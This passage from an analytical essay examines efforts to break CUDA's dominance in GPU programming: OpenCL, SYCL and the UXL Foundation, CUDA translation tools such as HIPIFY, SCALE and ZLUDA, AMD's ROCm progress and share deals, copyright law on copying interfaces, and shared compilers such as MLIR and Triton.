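Lattner's argument centers on Apple's departure from OpenCL. Apple wanted to add C++ features quickly and to keep new hardware secret until launch, and the committee's pace made both impossible. Apple introduced its own interface, Metal, in 2014, never brought OpenCL to the iPhone, and deprecated it on the Mac in 2018. Lattner concludes that committee efforts like OpenCL can never succeed.

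That claim is stronger than his evidence supports. Apple was the member that contributed a specification without a reference implementation, and because it sells complete phones and computers, it needed a cross-vendor standard less than almost any other member. His account of the secrecy is more convincing, partly because he describes his former employer's behaviour as well as everyone else's.

Khronos participants consider OpenCL a success. Trevett called it the most pervasive open standard of its kind, and Lattner agrees that it does well on Android phones and specialised signal processors. Desktop programs such as the photo editor darktable also use it, to run image filters on GPUs from several makers. In all these cases the developer doesn't know which chip the user will have, and running at all matters more than a moderate loss of speed. A company that trains language models chooses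 its own chips and loses money with each percentage point of lost performance, so it values speed over portability.

Trevett, who chaired the group that wrote the main alternative to CUDA, was also a vice president at Nvidia. In the Modular post, Lattner accuses Nvidia of deliberately holding back its own OpenCL software, for example by denying it access to Tensor Cores. Nvidia had an incentive to do this, as Katz and Shapiro's model would predict, but the missing feature alone doesn't prove that this was its motive. Lattner also writes that OpenCL support eventually "vanished", which overstates the case if he means Nvidia's support. Thacker counted Nvidia among the companies still backing OpenCL in 2020, and its drivers have supported version 3.0 since 2021.

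Two later groups had less effect. AMD, Arm, Imagination Technologies, MediaTek and Texas Instruments formed the Heterogeneous System Architecture (HSA) Foundation in 2012. According to Robertson's *AMD joins ARM, MediaTek, and others to form computing open standards group*, they wanted a single system architecture that would work across platforms and make programming easier. Neither Intel nor Nvidia joined. AMD later built the HSA runtime into ROCm, its alternative to CUDA, so the consortium's most lasting product serves mainly one member. Ampere, a processor company, and several AI chip start-ups formed the AI Platform Alliance in 2023. It has been more modest. Its members test and promote combinations of their products as alternatives to GPUs, which may help a buyer put together a server but gives developers no common language.

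### SYCL and oneAPI

Khronos's second attempt at a programming standard, SYCL (pronounced "sickle"), deals with the clumsiest part of OpenCL. It is a single-source model, so CPU code and kernels are in the same C++ file, as in CUDA. With the three lists already in memory that both processors can reach, the addition looks like this:

```
sycl::queue q;
q.parallel_for(sycl::range<1>(1024), [=](sycl::id<1> i) {
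    sum[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}).wait();
```

The first line opens a queue to the device the SYCL runtime selects. The second submits 1,024 copies of the code in braces, each with its own value of `i`, and the last waits for them to finish.

A SYCL compiler separates the kernel from the rest of the program and translates the kernel for each kind of chip the developer wants to support. DPC++, Intel's open-source SYCL compiler, can produce SPIR-V for Intel's GPUs, PTX for Nvidia's and machine code for AMD's, and can pack all three into one application. The application still relies on Nvidia's driver when it runs on an Nvidia GPU, but its owner can move it to another supported chip.

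SYCL also has the shared implementations that OpenCL lacked. Like DPC++, AdaptiveCpp, which began at Heidelberg University, supports GPUs from all three companies. A firm with a new chip can start from the oneAPI Construction Kit, which oneAPI describes as a framework for bringing SYCL and its libraries to new hardware, and write only the parts specific to its chip.

Intel did the most to turn SYCL from a specification into a usable platform. It entered the data-centre GPU market late, with no equivalent to CUDA, and an open standard offered a quicker way to attract software than a new proprietary language. In 2019 it announced oneAPI, which combines SYCL with libraries for AI, mathematics and communication between chips. The libraries fill another gap in OpenCL, which came with no tuned matrix multiplication.

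Intel's funding also made other chip companies wary, because adopting oneAPI would mean depending on compilers and libraries written mostly by Intel's engineers. Lattner describes the project as open in name but controlled in practice by one hardware vendor.

### The UXL Foundation takes over

Intel responded by handing oneAPI to a consortium, the Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation, which was set up under the Linux Foundation in September 2023. The Linux Foundation's *Unified Acceleration Foundation Forms to Drive Open Accelerated Compute and Cross-Platform Performance* presents it as an evolution of Intel's initiative. The UXL Foundation's website lists the oneAPI specification and six libraries as its projects, but no profiler or debugger. The most important libraries for AI are oneDNN, which provides the building blocks of neural networks, oneMath, for linear algebra and related mathematics,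 and oneCCL, for communication between chips. They correspond roughly to Nvidia's cuDNN, cuBLAS and NCCL.

The mathematics library, oneMath, shows how such a layer can support several chips without a large engineering team. It passes each call from a program to a library from the chip's maker. A Fourier transform, for example, can go to Nvidia's cuFFT or AMD's rocFFT. Each chipmaker tunes its library for the hardware it knows. But oneMath works only as well as the vendor's library, and a small chip company may not have one.

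Membership grew from more than 30 organisations after a year, according to Intel's *Open Source, Open Standard, Open Governance*, to over 40 by September 2025. The UXL Foundation's *Become a Member* sets the annual fee at $20,000 for a steering member, $5,000 for a general member and nothing for a contributor, on top of any Linux Foundation dues. If eight steering members and 32 general members paid these fees, the total would be $320,000 a year, though it may be lower because some members may be contributors. That would pay for perhaps one experienced compiler engineer, so nearly all the engineering has to come from the members' own staff.

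Most of it seems to come from Intel. Phoronix's *Intel oneDNN 3.6 Improves Performance For Granite Rapids, Initial Xe2 Optimizations* credits Intel engineers with a release of the neural-network library a year after the library had formally moved to the foundation, though it also notes growing support for Arm and POWER processors and for AMD and Nvidia GPUs. The foundation's first chair came from Codeplay, an Intel subsidiary. Managers from Qualcomm and Arm took over as co-chairs in 2025. UXL Foundation's *Welcoming new co-chairs of the Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation Steering Committee* (2025) lists among their goals finding more maintainers and "removing reliance on any one member to provide services", which implies that such reliance existed.

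The free-rider model suggested that members would write backends for their own chips and neglect shared work that favours no particular member. The UXL Foundation's record for 2025 fits this well. Its *Advancing Portable Acceleration Across Architectures in 2025* (2026) lists achievements including four kinds of mathematics routine for Arm processors, a connection to AMD's sparse-matrix library, and support for systems with RISC-V host processors. The foundation admits gaps in public testing infrastructure and the number of community maintainers.

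### Promises and deliveries

Reuters reported in March 2024 that the foundation's technical committee planned to settle its specifications in the first half of that year and bring them to maturity by the end of it. Supporting Nvidia's hardware was a longer-term aim. By 2026 the foundation had kept part of its promise, as its libraries ran on more kinds of chip. But its goals for that year still included updated specifications and guidance on how developers could check that a product met the standard.

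Its other targets for 2026 were small, and included three public demonstrations, two new steering members, 20% more stars on GitHub (where it publishes its code) and 500 more newsletter subscribers. None of these would show whether a PyTorch model runs at a competitive speed on two vendors' GPUs. One clear result is the new interest group for memory-centric chips, which do some calculations in or near memory and so need to move less data. Samsung, a steering member, makes such chips and stands to benefit from a standard way to program them.

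The biggest change came in October 2026, when AMD joined as a steering member. AMD and Nvidia had both stayed out for three years. Nvidia probably did so because the market leader loses most from compatibility. AMD had ROCm to develop, and putting engineers on oneAPI would have strengthened a platform led by Intel. AMD changed its mind over CPU software. It had kept its own modified version of oneDNN, called ZenDNN, for running PyTorch on its processors, and is now merging its improvements into the common library, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Intel will work together to create a single PyTorch code* describes as driven by Intel.

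The agreement shows that companies competing hard for CPU customers can share performance-critical code. But AMD's and Intel's CPUs already use the same x86 instruction set, so one optimisation often helps both. Their GPUs have different instructions and need different kernels. Gibson (2026), in *AMD and Intel collaborate to simplify AI development on x86 systems*, adds that the companies are also designing common x86 instructions for matrix multiplication, which aligns their hardware as well as their software. There is no comparable plan for GPUs, where Nvidia's lead is largest.

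In late November 2026 the foundation's home page still listed only seven steering members: Arm, Fujitsu, Google Cloud, Imagination, Intel, Qualcomm and Samsung. AMD was missing, and so was GE HealthCare, which had joined at the first anniversary, according to oneAPI's *GE HealthCare and SK Hynix join UXL Foundation on one year anniversary*. The page may be out of date. If it isn't, the foundation has lost a steering member that buys accelerators for its products rather than selling them. Of the seven, only Google Cloud runs a very large fleet of Nvidia GPUs, and Google has its own TPUs to promote.

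### Measuring performance portability

Since conformance tests leave out speed, researchers need another way to judge a portable program. Simon Pennycook, Jason Sewall and Victor Lee of Intel proposed a widely used score in 2016. For each chip, they divide the program's speed by a reference speed to get an efficiency *e* between 0 and 1. The score for *n* chips is the harmonic mean of the efficiencies:

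*P* = *n* ÷ (1/*e*₁ + 1/*e*₂ + … + 1/*e*ₙ)

If the program fails to run on any chip in the set, the score is zero.

A program with efficiencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three chips has a harmonic mean score of 3 ÷ (1.11 + 1.25 + 2.50), or about 0.62, whereas the ordinary average is 0.70. If the best possible program takes one hour on each chip, this one takes 1.11, 1.25 and 2.5 hours, and the score is the best program's total of 3 hours divided by this one's 4.86. Perfecting the program on the first chip would raise the score only to 0.63, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 on the third would raise it to 0.74.

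The score depends heavily on which chips are in the set. Without the third chip, the same program scores 0.85, and adding a fourth that can't run it reduces the score to zero. A CUDA program that runs only on Nvidia GPUs therefore scores zero on any set that includes an AMD GPU, however fast it is on Nvidia's. The score also depends on whether researchers measure efficiency against the chip's theoretical peak or against the fastest program anyone has written for it. The second choice inflates every program's efficiency on a new chip with poor software, because even the fastest program there is slow. A buyer comparing the prices of two chips also needs the individual efficiencies, which the mean hides.

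### Where SYCL keeps up with CUDA

In scientific computing, SYCL is often as fast as the vendors' native languages, or nearly so. István Reguly tested it in 2023 on GPUs from Intel, Nvidia and AMD, using programs whose speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. On average, SYCL was slightly faster than the native languages on the GPUs but slower on CPUs. The choice of programs probably helped, because when the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data, a compiler can get most of the available speed by reading memory in a sensible order.

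Manuel Costanzo, Enzo Rucci and colleagues got a similar result that year with a program that searches protein databases. The CUDA and SYCL versions performed about equally on Nvidia GPUs, and the SYCL version also ran on AMD's and Intel's. GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules, is a more demanding case. It runs steps that last well under a millisecond, so even small delays in launching kernels slow it significantly. Its developers chose SYCL for AMD and Intel GPUs and reported in 2024 that portability had not greatly reduced speed on AMD's MI250X. They kept CUDA for Nvidia's chips, so they maintain two versions of their GPU code.

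These results make it hard to argue that a common language is inherently slow. They are weaker evidence about AI, where most of the time goes into matrix units and a few intensively tuned kernels. According to PyTorch's *Intel GPU & CPU Enabling Status and Feature Plan*, Intel's engineers planned in 2026 to add SYCL-TLA, a collection of matrix routines adapted from an Nvidia library, alongside oneDNN and the kernel language Triton. So although SYCL was meant for every vendor, in PyTorch it mostly serves as the native language of Intel's GPUs, while AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs have their own kernels.

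### The cost of rewriting

SYCL offers a developer with working CUDA code little immediate reward for moving it. After months of rewriting and checking results, the new version will be about as fast on the GPUs the developer already owns. The gain comes only when the developer next buys hardware. Government laboratories have had a stronger reason to make the effort, because some of their largest computers don't use Nvidia GPUs. Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, for example, uses Intel's.

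Tool support for SYCL has also been slow to arrive. CMake, a program that many C++ projects use to manage compilation, has supported CUDA as a native language since 2017. Khronos Group's *CMake now speaks SYCL* (2026) announced the same support for SYCL in November 2026, as an experimental feature that users have to switch on. Until then, developers had to write more of the build logic for SYCL themselves.

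Intel tried early on to reduce the work of rewriting. When the UXL Foundation was formed, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that oneAPI already included a tool for adapting AI software written for Nvidia's GPUs. Such a tool converts the source once, and the developer must then finish and maintain the SYCL code.

A newer project called chipStar lets developers use OpenCL without rewriting their code in it. It compiles kernels written in CUDA, or in AMD's similar language HIP, to SPIR-V and runs them through OpenCL. Khronos Group (2026) reports that three scientific applications written in HIP now run this way on Aurora's Intel GPUs: the molecular simulator OpenMM, the numerical library libCEED and part of the quantum chemistry program GAMESS.

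## Copying CUDA's interface: ROCm, translation tools and the law

Developers must rewrite their CUDA programs to use OpenCL or SYCL. A chip company can avoid this by supporting existing CUDA programs on its chips with few or no changes, and it doesn't need anyone else to agree to a specification first. AMD has worked on this since 2016 through ROCm, which has its own compiler, libraries, tools and driver.

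Tools for running CUDA programs on other chips work at different stages. AMD's HIPIFY rewrites the source code in HIP, a language modelled closely on CUDA. SCALE, a product of the London company Spectral Compute, compiles the original source for AMD's chips. ZLUDA, an open-source project, translates applications already compiled for Nvidia's chips. A tool that works at a later stage leaves less work for the developer, but it has to reproduce more of Nvidia's platform exactly.

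### Translating the source code

The CUDA kernel that adds two lists is already valid HIP. Only the code around it changes, and most of the changes are new names:

```
#include <hip/hip_runtime.h>                         // cuda_runtime.h

hipMalloc(&x, bytes);                                // cudaMalloc
hipMemcpy(x, input, bytes, hipMemcpyHostToDevice);   // cudaMemcpy, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice
add<<<4, 256>>>(x, y, sum, 1024);                    // unchanged
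hipDeviceSynchronize();                              // cudaDeviceSynchronize
```

The comments give the CUDA names that HIPIFY replaces. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* describes two versions of the tool. One matches patterns in the text, and the other parses the whole program, which requires a working CUDA installation. AMD scanned one of Nvidia's sample programs and found 15 references to CUDA in 512 lines, all of which HIPIFY could convert.

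Trouble starts when a kernel relies on Nvidia's hardware. This one adds up a list in groups:

```
__global__ void partialSums(const float* x, float* out)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    float v = x[i];
    for (int step = 16; step > 0; step /= 2)
        v += __shfl_down(v, step);
    if (threadIdx.x % warpSize == 0) out[i / warpSize] = v;
}
```

The `__shfl_down` function gives each thread the value held by the thread `step` places further along in its warp. Current CUDA uses a longer name and also requires a mask marking the participating threads. On an Nvidia GPU, a warp has 32 threads, so after steps of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first thread holds the total for its warp and writes it to memory. Given a list of 1,024 ones, the GPU writes 32 sums of 32, which correctly add up to 1,024.

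AMD's data-centre GPUs up to the MI355X have 64 threads in a warp. The first thread still collects only 32 values, but the kernel now writes one sum for every 64, so the GPU writes 16 sums of 32 and the total is 512. The program compiles and runs without an error message. Starting the loop at `warpSize / 2` corrects the total on both companies' chips, but a programmer has to find the bug first. ENCCS's *Porting Applications to HIP*, a set of training slides, advises programmers to search their code for the number 32 "just in case".

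Masks cause a similar fault. A 32-bit mask has one bit for each thread in an Nvidia warp, so it covers only half the threads on a chip whose warps have 64. Spectral Compute's *Inline PTX support* recommends writing −1 to mark every thread, which sets all the bits in a mask of any size.

Some CUDA programmers also insert lines of PTX in their C++ to get a particular instruction. HIP has no equivalent, so they must rewrite those lines by hand. They must also replace any library that has no HIP version. AMD's *HIPIFY Documentation* (2026) warns of this and adds that code optimised for Nvidia's GPUs may need more work to run fast on AMD's. HIPIFY's own speed can't be measured separately, because its output is ordinary HIP code that runs as fast as the original kernel's design allows on the new chip.

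*CASS* (Heakl, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on correctness. It tested HIPIFY on 369 tasks, and 87.5% of the translated programs compiled and gave exactly the right output. It used only tasks that could run on both companies' chips, which left out many of the hardest cases. While collecting examples, the researchers also discarded about 43.9% of their CUDA files because HIPIFY failed to convert them. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a language model had written many of the files and some contained errors. HIPIFY also had no translations for several functions that use Nvidia's Tensor Cores, and for AI that gap matters more than either percentage.

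A project that converts its code once ends up with two versions to maintain. *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) describes a scientific program whose developers avoid this by keeping only the CUDA source and running HIPIFY each time they build for AMD. This works only if the translated code needs no manual repairs.

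### Recompiling the original source

SCALE replaces nvcc, Nvidia's compiler, and accepts the same commands. It converts both the C++ and any inline PTX into LLVM's intermediate representation and then into AMD's machine code (Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues, *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*, 2025). SCALE has its own versions of CUDA's functions for managing memory and launching kernels, and it passes many library calls to AMD's equivalent libraries. On a 64-thread chip it can treat each hardware warp as two warps of 32, so the partial-sums kernel would give the right answer without changes.

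Spectral Compute's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* (2026) gives an example of the PTX translation. Nvidia's `lop3` instruction applies any logical operation to three numbers in one step. The operation in the example takes two instructions on AMD's chips, and SCALE's compiler finds them.

Reproducing nvcc's mistakes is harder. CUDA has no formal specification, so a program is valid if nvcc accepts it. In one of Spectral's examples, a programmer initializes data in shared memory, which CUDA doesn't allow, and nvcc ignores the initial value instead of reporting an error. Existing programs may contain such code, so SCALE has a mode that imitates nvcc.

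In early 2025 SCALE covered about 60% of CUDA's interface. By April 2026, according to Spectral Compute, it covered 90% of the runtime interface, which most programs use, 70% of the lower-level driver interface and all of cuBLAS. The company tests it on 23 open-source projects, including llama.cpp, which runs language models, and the machine-learning library XGBoost. But a program may still fail if a single function it needs is missing, and Spectral's list of supported libraries doesn't include cuDNN or NCCL, the two that AI developers would miss most.

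In May 2026 Spectral Compute reported that programs from Rodinia, an academic benchmark suite, ran 6.19 times as fast with SCALE as with HIP on AMD's MI300X. SCALE was faster on 10 of the 14 programs, and by 33.8 times on one. If 6.19 is an arithmetic mean, that one program accounts for 39% of it. A gap that large suggests AMD's compiler handled a few programs very badly. On Nvidia's B300, programs compiled with SCALE averaged 98% of the speed they reached with nvcc. This comparison is more informative because nvcc is a much stronger competitor.

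### Translating finished applications

ZLUDA is for users who don't have the source code. It presents itself to the application as Nvidia's driver, takes the PTX inside the application and compiles it for an AMD GPU. In Heakl and colleagues' test, it got only 19.2% of source-code tasks and 7.9% of assembly tasks right. The researchers blame optimisations that Nvidia applies below the level of PTX, but losing those would slow a program down without making its results wrong. A more likely reason is that ZLUDA was unfinished. Its *Quick start* warns that the current version will probably not work with a user's application yet.

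When ZLUDA works, it can improve performance a lot. Version 6 raised the frame rate of *Mafia II*, a 2010 game that uses Nvidia's PhysX effects, from 26.2 to 80.2 frames per second on an AMD card, according to HotHardware's *ZLUDA Lets AMD Radeon GPUs Run NVIDIA PhysX Games*. Without ZLUDA, the CPU has to calculate those effects, so the result doesn't show how close an AMD GPU comes to the performance of an Nvidia GPU.

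ZLUDA's main problem has been funding. Andrzej Janik started it in 2020 for Intel's GPUs and abandoned it in 2021. AMD funded its revival from about 2022, stopped in 2024 and then made Janik rebuild the code it had paid for. *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a second, undisclosed sponsor has also stopped funding the project, and that Janik calls ZLUDA a "weekend project" again.

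The free-rider model explains some of this, since every rival chip company could benefit from a good translator. The cost is small, and the UXL Foundation's membership fees would probably cover a project of ZLUDA's size, though the members might not want the legal risk.

### ROCm's progress to late 2026

These tools are only as useful as the platform underneath them. ROCm had a poor reputation for years, and Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) documented why after testing AMD's MI300X for five months for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip should have beaten Nvidia's H100 and H200 on specifications and cost, but they found that it fell well short of its specifications in practice. SemiAnalysis then put AMD's chance of closing the gap with Nvidia at 0%.

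By July 2026 the firm had raised that to a "great" chance, subject to two risks. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, credit AMD with faster releases and much better support in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. AMD's MI355X, running AMD's own serving software, had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on a recent model, MiniMax M3. They also praise AMD for having leaders who can force change, in contrast to "committee style leadership".

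AMD's software is now weakest on work that spans many machines. To serve a large model cheaply, operators combine techniques such as low-precision numbers, separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers, and spreading the model's parts over dozens of GPUs. AMD's software supports each of these, but combinations can fail. In one configuration, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 94% on a mathematics test at every load except 64 simultaneous requests, where it scored about 80%. A user might not notice such a fault for some time.

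Automated tests catch faults like this, but AMD's tests still trailed Nvidia's. The most useful tests block any change to vLLM that fails them. AMD had hoped to have at least 90% as many of these as CUDA had by July, but it missed the target after managers moved the necessary GPUs to other work. There were no equivalent nightly tests for large deployments that use AMD's own network card.

This shortage of stable machines for AMD's own engineers and tests is one of the two risks. Even after planned additions, AMD would have less than a tenth of the capacity that Nvidia reserves for internal development. The other risk is in producing Helios, AMD's first system to connect 72 GPUs in one rack, which is slow to assemble because it has many internal cables. Liang (2026), in *AMD's Helios gains ground in challenge to Nvidia's CUDA*, also doubts whether Helios will ship on time and whether ROCm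 will be stable in large clusters.

AMD neglected its own tests even though it keeps nearly all the benefit of them. I'd have expected that from a consortium, whose members share the benefit. A single firm can act faster than a committee but can also set the wrong priorities.

SemiAnalysis knows ROCm well but is not a neutral observer. It reports more ROCm bugs than anyone else, contributes fixes and advises AMD's managers. It also expects Nvidia to keep growing, so the "great" chance it describes is for AMD to gain market share, not for buyers to be able to swap one company's chips for the other's.

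AMD is also making its hardware more like Nvidia's. The MI455X, the GPU in Helios, has 32 threads per warp, and Shan and colleagues call its instruction set a clone of the one in Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 generation. A new unit for moving data into fast memory is almost identical to Hopper's. The chip supports NVFP4, a four-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell. These changes should make CUDA kernels easier to port to AMD.

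They also make some of AMD's earlier work obsolete, because the MI455X needs different kernels from the MI355X. If a programmer had fixed the partial-sums kernel for 64 threads by changing 16 to 32, it would return 2,048 on the new chip. In July PyTorch's support for the MI455X was still only a basic framework, without the most important kernels or any machines to test them on.

AMD released ROCm 10 later in 2026. It advertises average gains over ROCm 7 of 3.3 times for running models and 2.4 times for training them on the same hardware, partly thanks to AI agents that optimise kernels. According to the footnotes, AMD compared ROCm 7.0 with a tuned preview based on version 7.2.2, so it didn't measure ROCm 10. It also used different or newer serving software for two of the three models in the comparison for running models. The gains may well be real for someone who updates everything at once,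 but they don't measure the gap between AMD and Nvidia. A more modest sign of progress is that AMD now releases a new version about every six weeks and, according to AMD (2026), has reached 10.2.0.

### Paying customers to switch

AMD offered its largest customers shares as well as better software. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, and in early 2026 it made a similar deal with Meta. Each customer earns its shares in stages by buying up to six gigawatts' worth of GPUs, and the last stage also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. Shan and colleagues estimate that the full award would return about 105% of what the customer spends on the racks.

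At $600, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. If that is 105% of the purchases, the purchases come to about $91 billion. Neither number measures the cost of leaving CUDA. Porting cost $20 million in the earlier invented example, and even a hundred times that would be about 2% of the award's value.

Most of the award must therefore pay OpenAI and Meta for taking a risk on a new rack design and for giving AMD's other potential customers a reason to expect good software. Models of network effects predict that a large first mover is valuable because it raises others' expectations in this way. The award is also cheaper for AMD than it looks. AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the OpenAI deal, so if they reach $600, its other shareholders will have gained roughly $700 billion.

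Generous terms may still not be enough. Most of Meta's orders are for a version of the MI455X with half the computing silicon and about a third of the memory, which suits the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's TBD Lab, which develops its most advanced AI models, has no interest in that version and would prefer Nvidia's Rubin. A university laboratory gets no shares, so it benefits from these deals only through the software AMD improves for its big customers.

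### What the law allows

The leading American case on copying a software interface is *Google v. Oracle*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Google wanted Java programmers to write for its Android phones, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which give each function's name, its inputs and its place in the library. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions. The court held, by six votes to two, that the copying was fair use.

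The court reasoned that declaring code is more functional than most of what copyright protects, and that Google took only 0.4% of the Java library, the amount programmers needed to apply their existing skills. It also noted that Google used the code on a new kind of device, in a market where Java's owner was poorly placed to compete.

The first two reasons apply well to CUDA. A company that copies the name and inputs of `cudaMalloc` but writes its own code to reserve the memory does much the same as Google did. The other reasons apply less well, because AMD sells chips for the same data centres as Nvidia and hopes to take sales from it. AMD could argue that its chips are a new platform, as phones were in Google's case, but the comparison is less natural.

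The court also did not decide whether copyright protects interfaces. It assumed so for the sake of argument and found fair use, which depends on the facts of each case. The ruling doesn't let anyone copy the code inside Nvidia's libraries, infringe its patents or break a contract. SCALE and ZLUDA need CUDA's exact function names, whereas HIP changes them but keeps much the same structure. Nvidia is not known to have sued anyone over HIP, which is reassuring but creates no legal right.

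European law is clearer. The EU's Software Directive excludes the ideas and principles behind a program's interfaces from copyright. A lawful user may study how a program behaves, and may decompile parts of it if that is the only way to make an independently written program work with others. The directive overrides contract terms that forbid either, but not patents. It also bars anyone from using what they learn to write a program whose code is substantially similar to the original.

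The difference between the two systems is clearest in a dispute over SAS, a statistics package. World Programming, a British company, studied SAS under licence and wrote a competing product that could run SAS programs. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that copyright in a program doesn't cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. SAS's copyright claim in the United States also failed, in 2023, but by then SAS had won $79 million there because World Programming had broken its licence and obtained the software by deception.

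Contracts may be a bigger danger than copyright for CUDA's imitators, especially since Nvidia's licence restricts translating its tools' output. Britain kept the European rules after leaving the EU, which helps Spectral Compute at home. But most of the largest AI buyers are American, so a tool that is lawful only in Europe would miss much of the market.

### Following an interface that a rival controls

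Even where copying CUDA's interface is lawful, copiers have to keep up with Nvidia's changes. AMD's HIPIFY manual of March 2026 lists tests with CUDA versions up to 12.9.1, although Nvidia had released CUDA 13 seven months earlier. The layers below the interface change even more. Heakl and colleagues trained a language model to translate machine code for Nvidia's A100 into machine code for AMD's chips. The model got 69% of tasks right, but only 32.5% when given code for the RTX 4090, an Nvidia chip two years newer than the A100.

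The usual reply is that old programs matter more than new features. In *Alternative(s) to run CUDA on non-Nvidia hardware*, a forum thread that alok-g started in July 2026, one commenter argued that CUDA's interface is well designed and thoroughly tested, so rivals should implement it instead of inventing another. Nvidia can't easily remove old functions that its customers' programs use, so a program that works on a copy of the interface today should keep working. Imitators can even take over an interface, as the makers of IBM-compatible PCs did.

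The strength of this reply depends on how long programs stay in use. A laboratory may use the same simulation code for decades, and a tool that only required recompiling would make switching worthwhile for much smaller buyers than a full port does. AI companies would benefit less from such a tool, which is a problem for AMD because they buy most of the chips. They rewrite their most important kernels for each generation of chips, so old code is worth less to them, and an imitator is likely to be late with the features that new kernels need.

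Another commenter in the thread complained that most alternatives copy CUDA's C++ and overlook its debuggers, profilers and support for other languages. Someone who appears to work for Spectral replied that the company was aiming for all of these and guessed that its profiler might be ready in 2027.

HIP uses different names from CUDA's, so AMD can add functions without waiting for Nvidia. But this makes AMD the owner of the interface, and Intel has as much reason to distrust HIP as AMD had to distrust Intel's oneAPI. SCALE's owner, Spectral, is more neutral because it sells no chips. SCALE offers optional extensions to CUDA, but it still has to follow whatever Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, does.

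A consortium could specify the parts of CUDA that existing programs rely on and publish conformance tests for them, which neither company has done. It wouldn't need Nvidia's consent or a new language, but it would need good legal advice. Chip companies would then have a stable specification to implement, and developers could see which of Nvidia's newer features would tie them to its chips. The UXL Foundation has the most suitable membership for this work, but it has put its effort into oneAPI.

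## Shared compilers and new kernel languages

A company that copies CUDA's interface has to follow Nvidia's changes. It could instead share a compiler with other companies and let developers write kernels in a language that no chip seller controls. Rivals compete by designing different chips, but they can share most of a compiler because much of the work of reading source code, finding errors and removing needless calculations is the same for any chip. Only the later steps, such as choosing instructions, depend on the hardware.

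### Eleven translators instead of thirty

Suppose developers use five languages and their customers own six kinds of chip. Covering every combination separately would take 30 translators. An intermediate representation (IR), the form in which a compiler holds a program between the source language and machine code, reduces the number to 11. Five convert the languages into the IR, and six convert the IR into machine code. The gain is greatest for a newcomer, because a company with a seventh chip would have to write only one more translator instead of five.

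LLVM did this for ordinary processors. Compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift all produce its IR, and each kind of processor has a backend that turns the IR into that processor's instructions. A CPU company that wrote one backend got Linux, web browsers and other compiled programs, as Lattner recalls in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (2025).

LLVM's IR is less suitable for AI chips. The blogger hiraditya describes it as roughly assembly language with types, which suits the last step before machine code but is too low-level for multiplying whole matrices. By the time a matrix multiplication reaches this form, it has usually become three nested loops of single multiplications and additions. A chip with matrix units could do a whole block of that work in one instruction, but its compiler would first have to recognise the loops as a matrix multiplication. The count of 11 therefore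 holds only if the IR preserves the information each backend needs.

### Common tools without a common platform

Google ran into this problem in 2018, when each AI framework represented models in its own way and often had its own compiler. Lattner, who was then working on software for Google's TPUs, designed MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation) with four colleagues. MLIR lets engineers define their own sets of operations, called dialects, and convert a program from one dialect to the next in small steps. A high-level dialect can represent a matrix multiplication as a single operation, a lower one can divide it into blocks, and the lowest corresponds to LLVM's IR. Pienaar (2022) calls this "progressive lowering" in *MLIR Fundamentals*.

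Google gave MLIR to the LLVM project, where no chip company controls it. Many AI compilers now use it, including Google's OpenXLA compiler project and parts of CUDA. Nvidia and its rivals no longer have to build these compiler tools from scratch.

MLIR is a toolkit for building IRs, so two companies can both use it and still have no IR in common. If one company's compiler produces a dialect that the other's backend doesn't accept, somebody has to write another translator, and the number of translators rises back towards 30.

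Lattner explains how this happened in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* (2025). Engineers added AI dialects early on, when project leaders had few agreed grounds for refusing them. Much of this work was for TensorFlow and didn't suit PyTorch or generative AI. Most of MLIR's first developers then left Google, many of them for competing chip companies, where they built proprietary software on the shared parts. Several teams tried to build a complete open path from an AI model to many kinds of chip, but Lattner judged that none had succeeded by April 2025. MLIR has since set up separate groups to oversee the core and the dialects.

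Google's role fits the earlier model of shared funding, in which one member with a large stake pays for most of the work. The chip companies shared the parts that customers never see but kept control of the parts that determine how fast their chips run.

### Triton

A common kernel language has to settle on one set of operations, which MLIR leaves open. The most successful so far is Triton, which Philippe Tillet began at Harvard University and continued at OpenAI. A CUDA programmer describes the work of one thread, whereas a Triton programmer describes operations on a whole block of data. Here is the addition kernel again:

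```
@triton.jit
def add(x, y, sum, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    inside = i < n
    a = tl.load(x + i, mask=inside)
    b = tl.load(y + i, mask=inside)
    tl.store(sum + i, a + b, mask=inside)

add[(4,)](x, y, sum, 1024, BLOCK=256)
```

The last line starts four copies of the program, each handling 256 elements. In copy 2, `i` is the whole list of positions from 512 to 767. The two loads fetch 256 numbers each. The mask replaces the `if` in the CUDA version, and the code doesn't mention threads.

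When Python reaches this function, Triton compiles the source code instead of running it as Python. It first converts the code into its own IR, in which a block of numbers is a single value. The compiler then assigns elements to threads, selects what to keep in shared memory and makes threads wait for one another where necessary. Then it produces LLVM's IR. For an Nvidia GPU, LLVM turns this into PTX, which Nvidia's software compiles for the specific chip. For an AMD GPU, LLVM generates the machine code directly.

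OpenAI's post introducing Triton includes the PTX for a similar kernel with blocks of 512. The compiler used 128 threads, or four Nvidia warps, and gave each thread four neighbouring elements to load with a single instruction. On an AMD GPU with 64 threads per warp, four warps would make 256 threads with two elements each, and the programmer wouldn't have to change anything.

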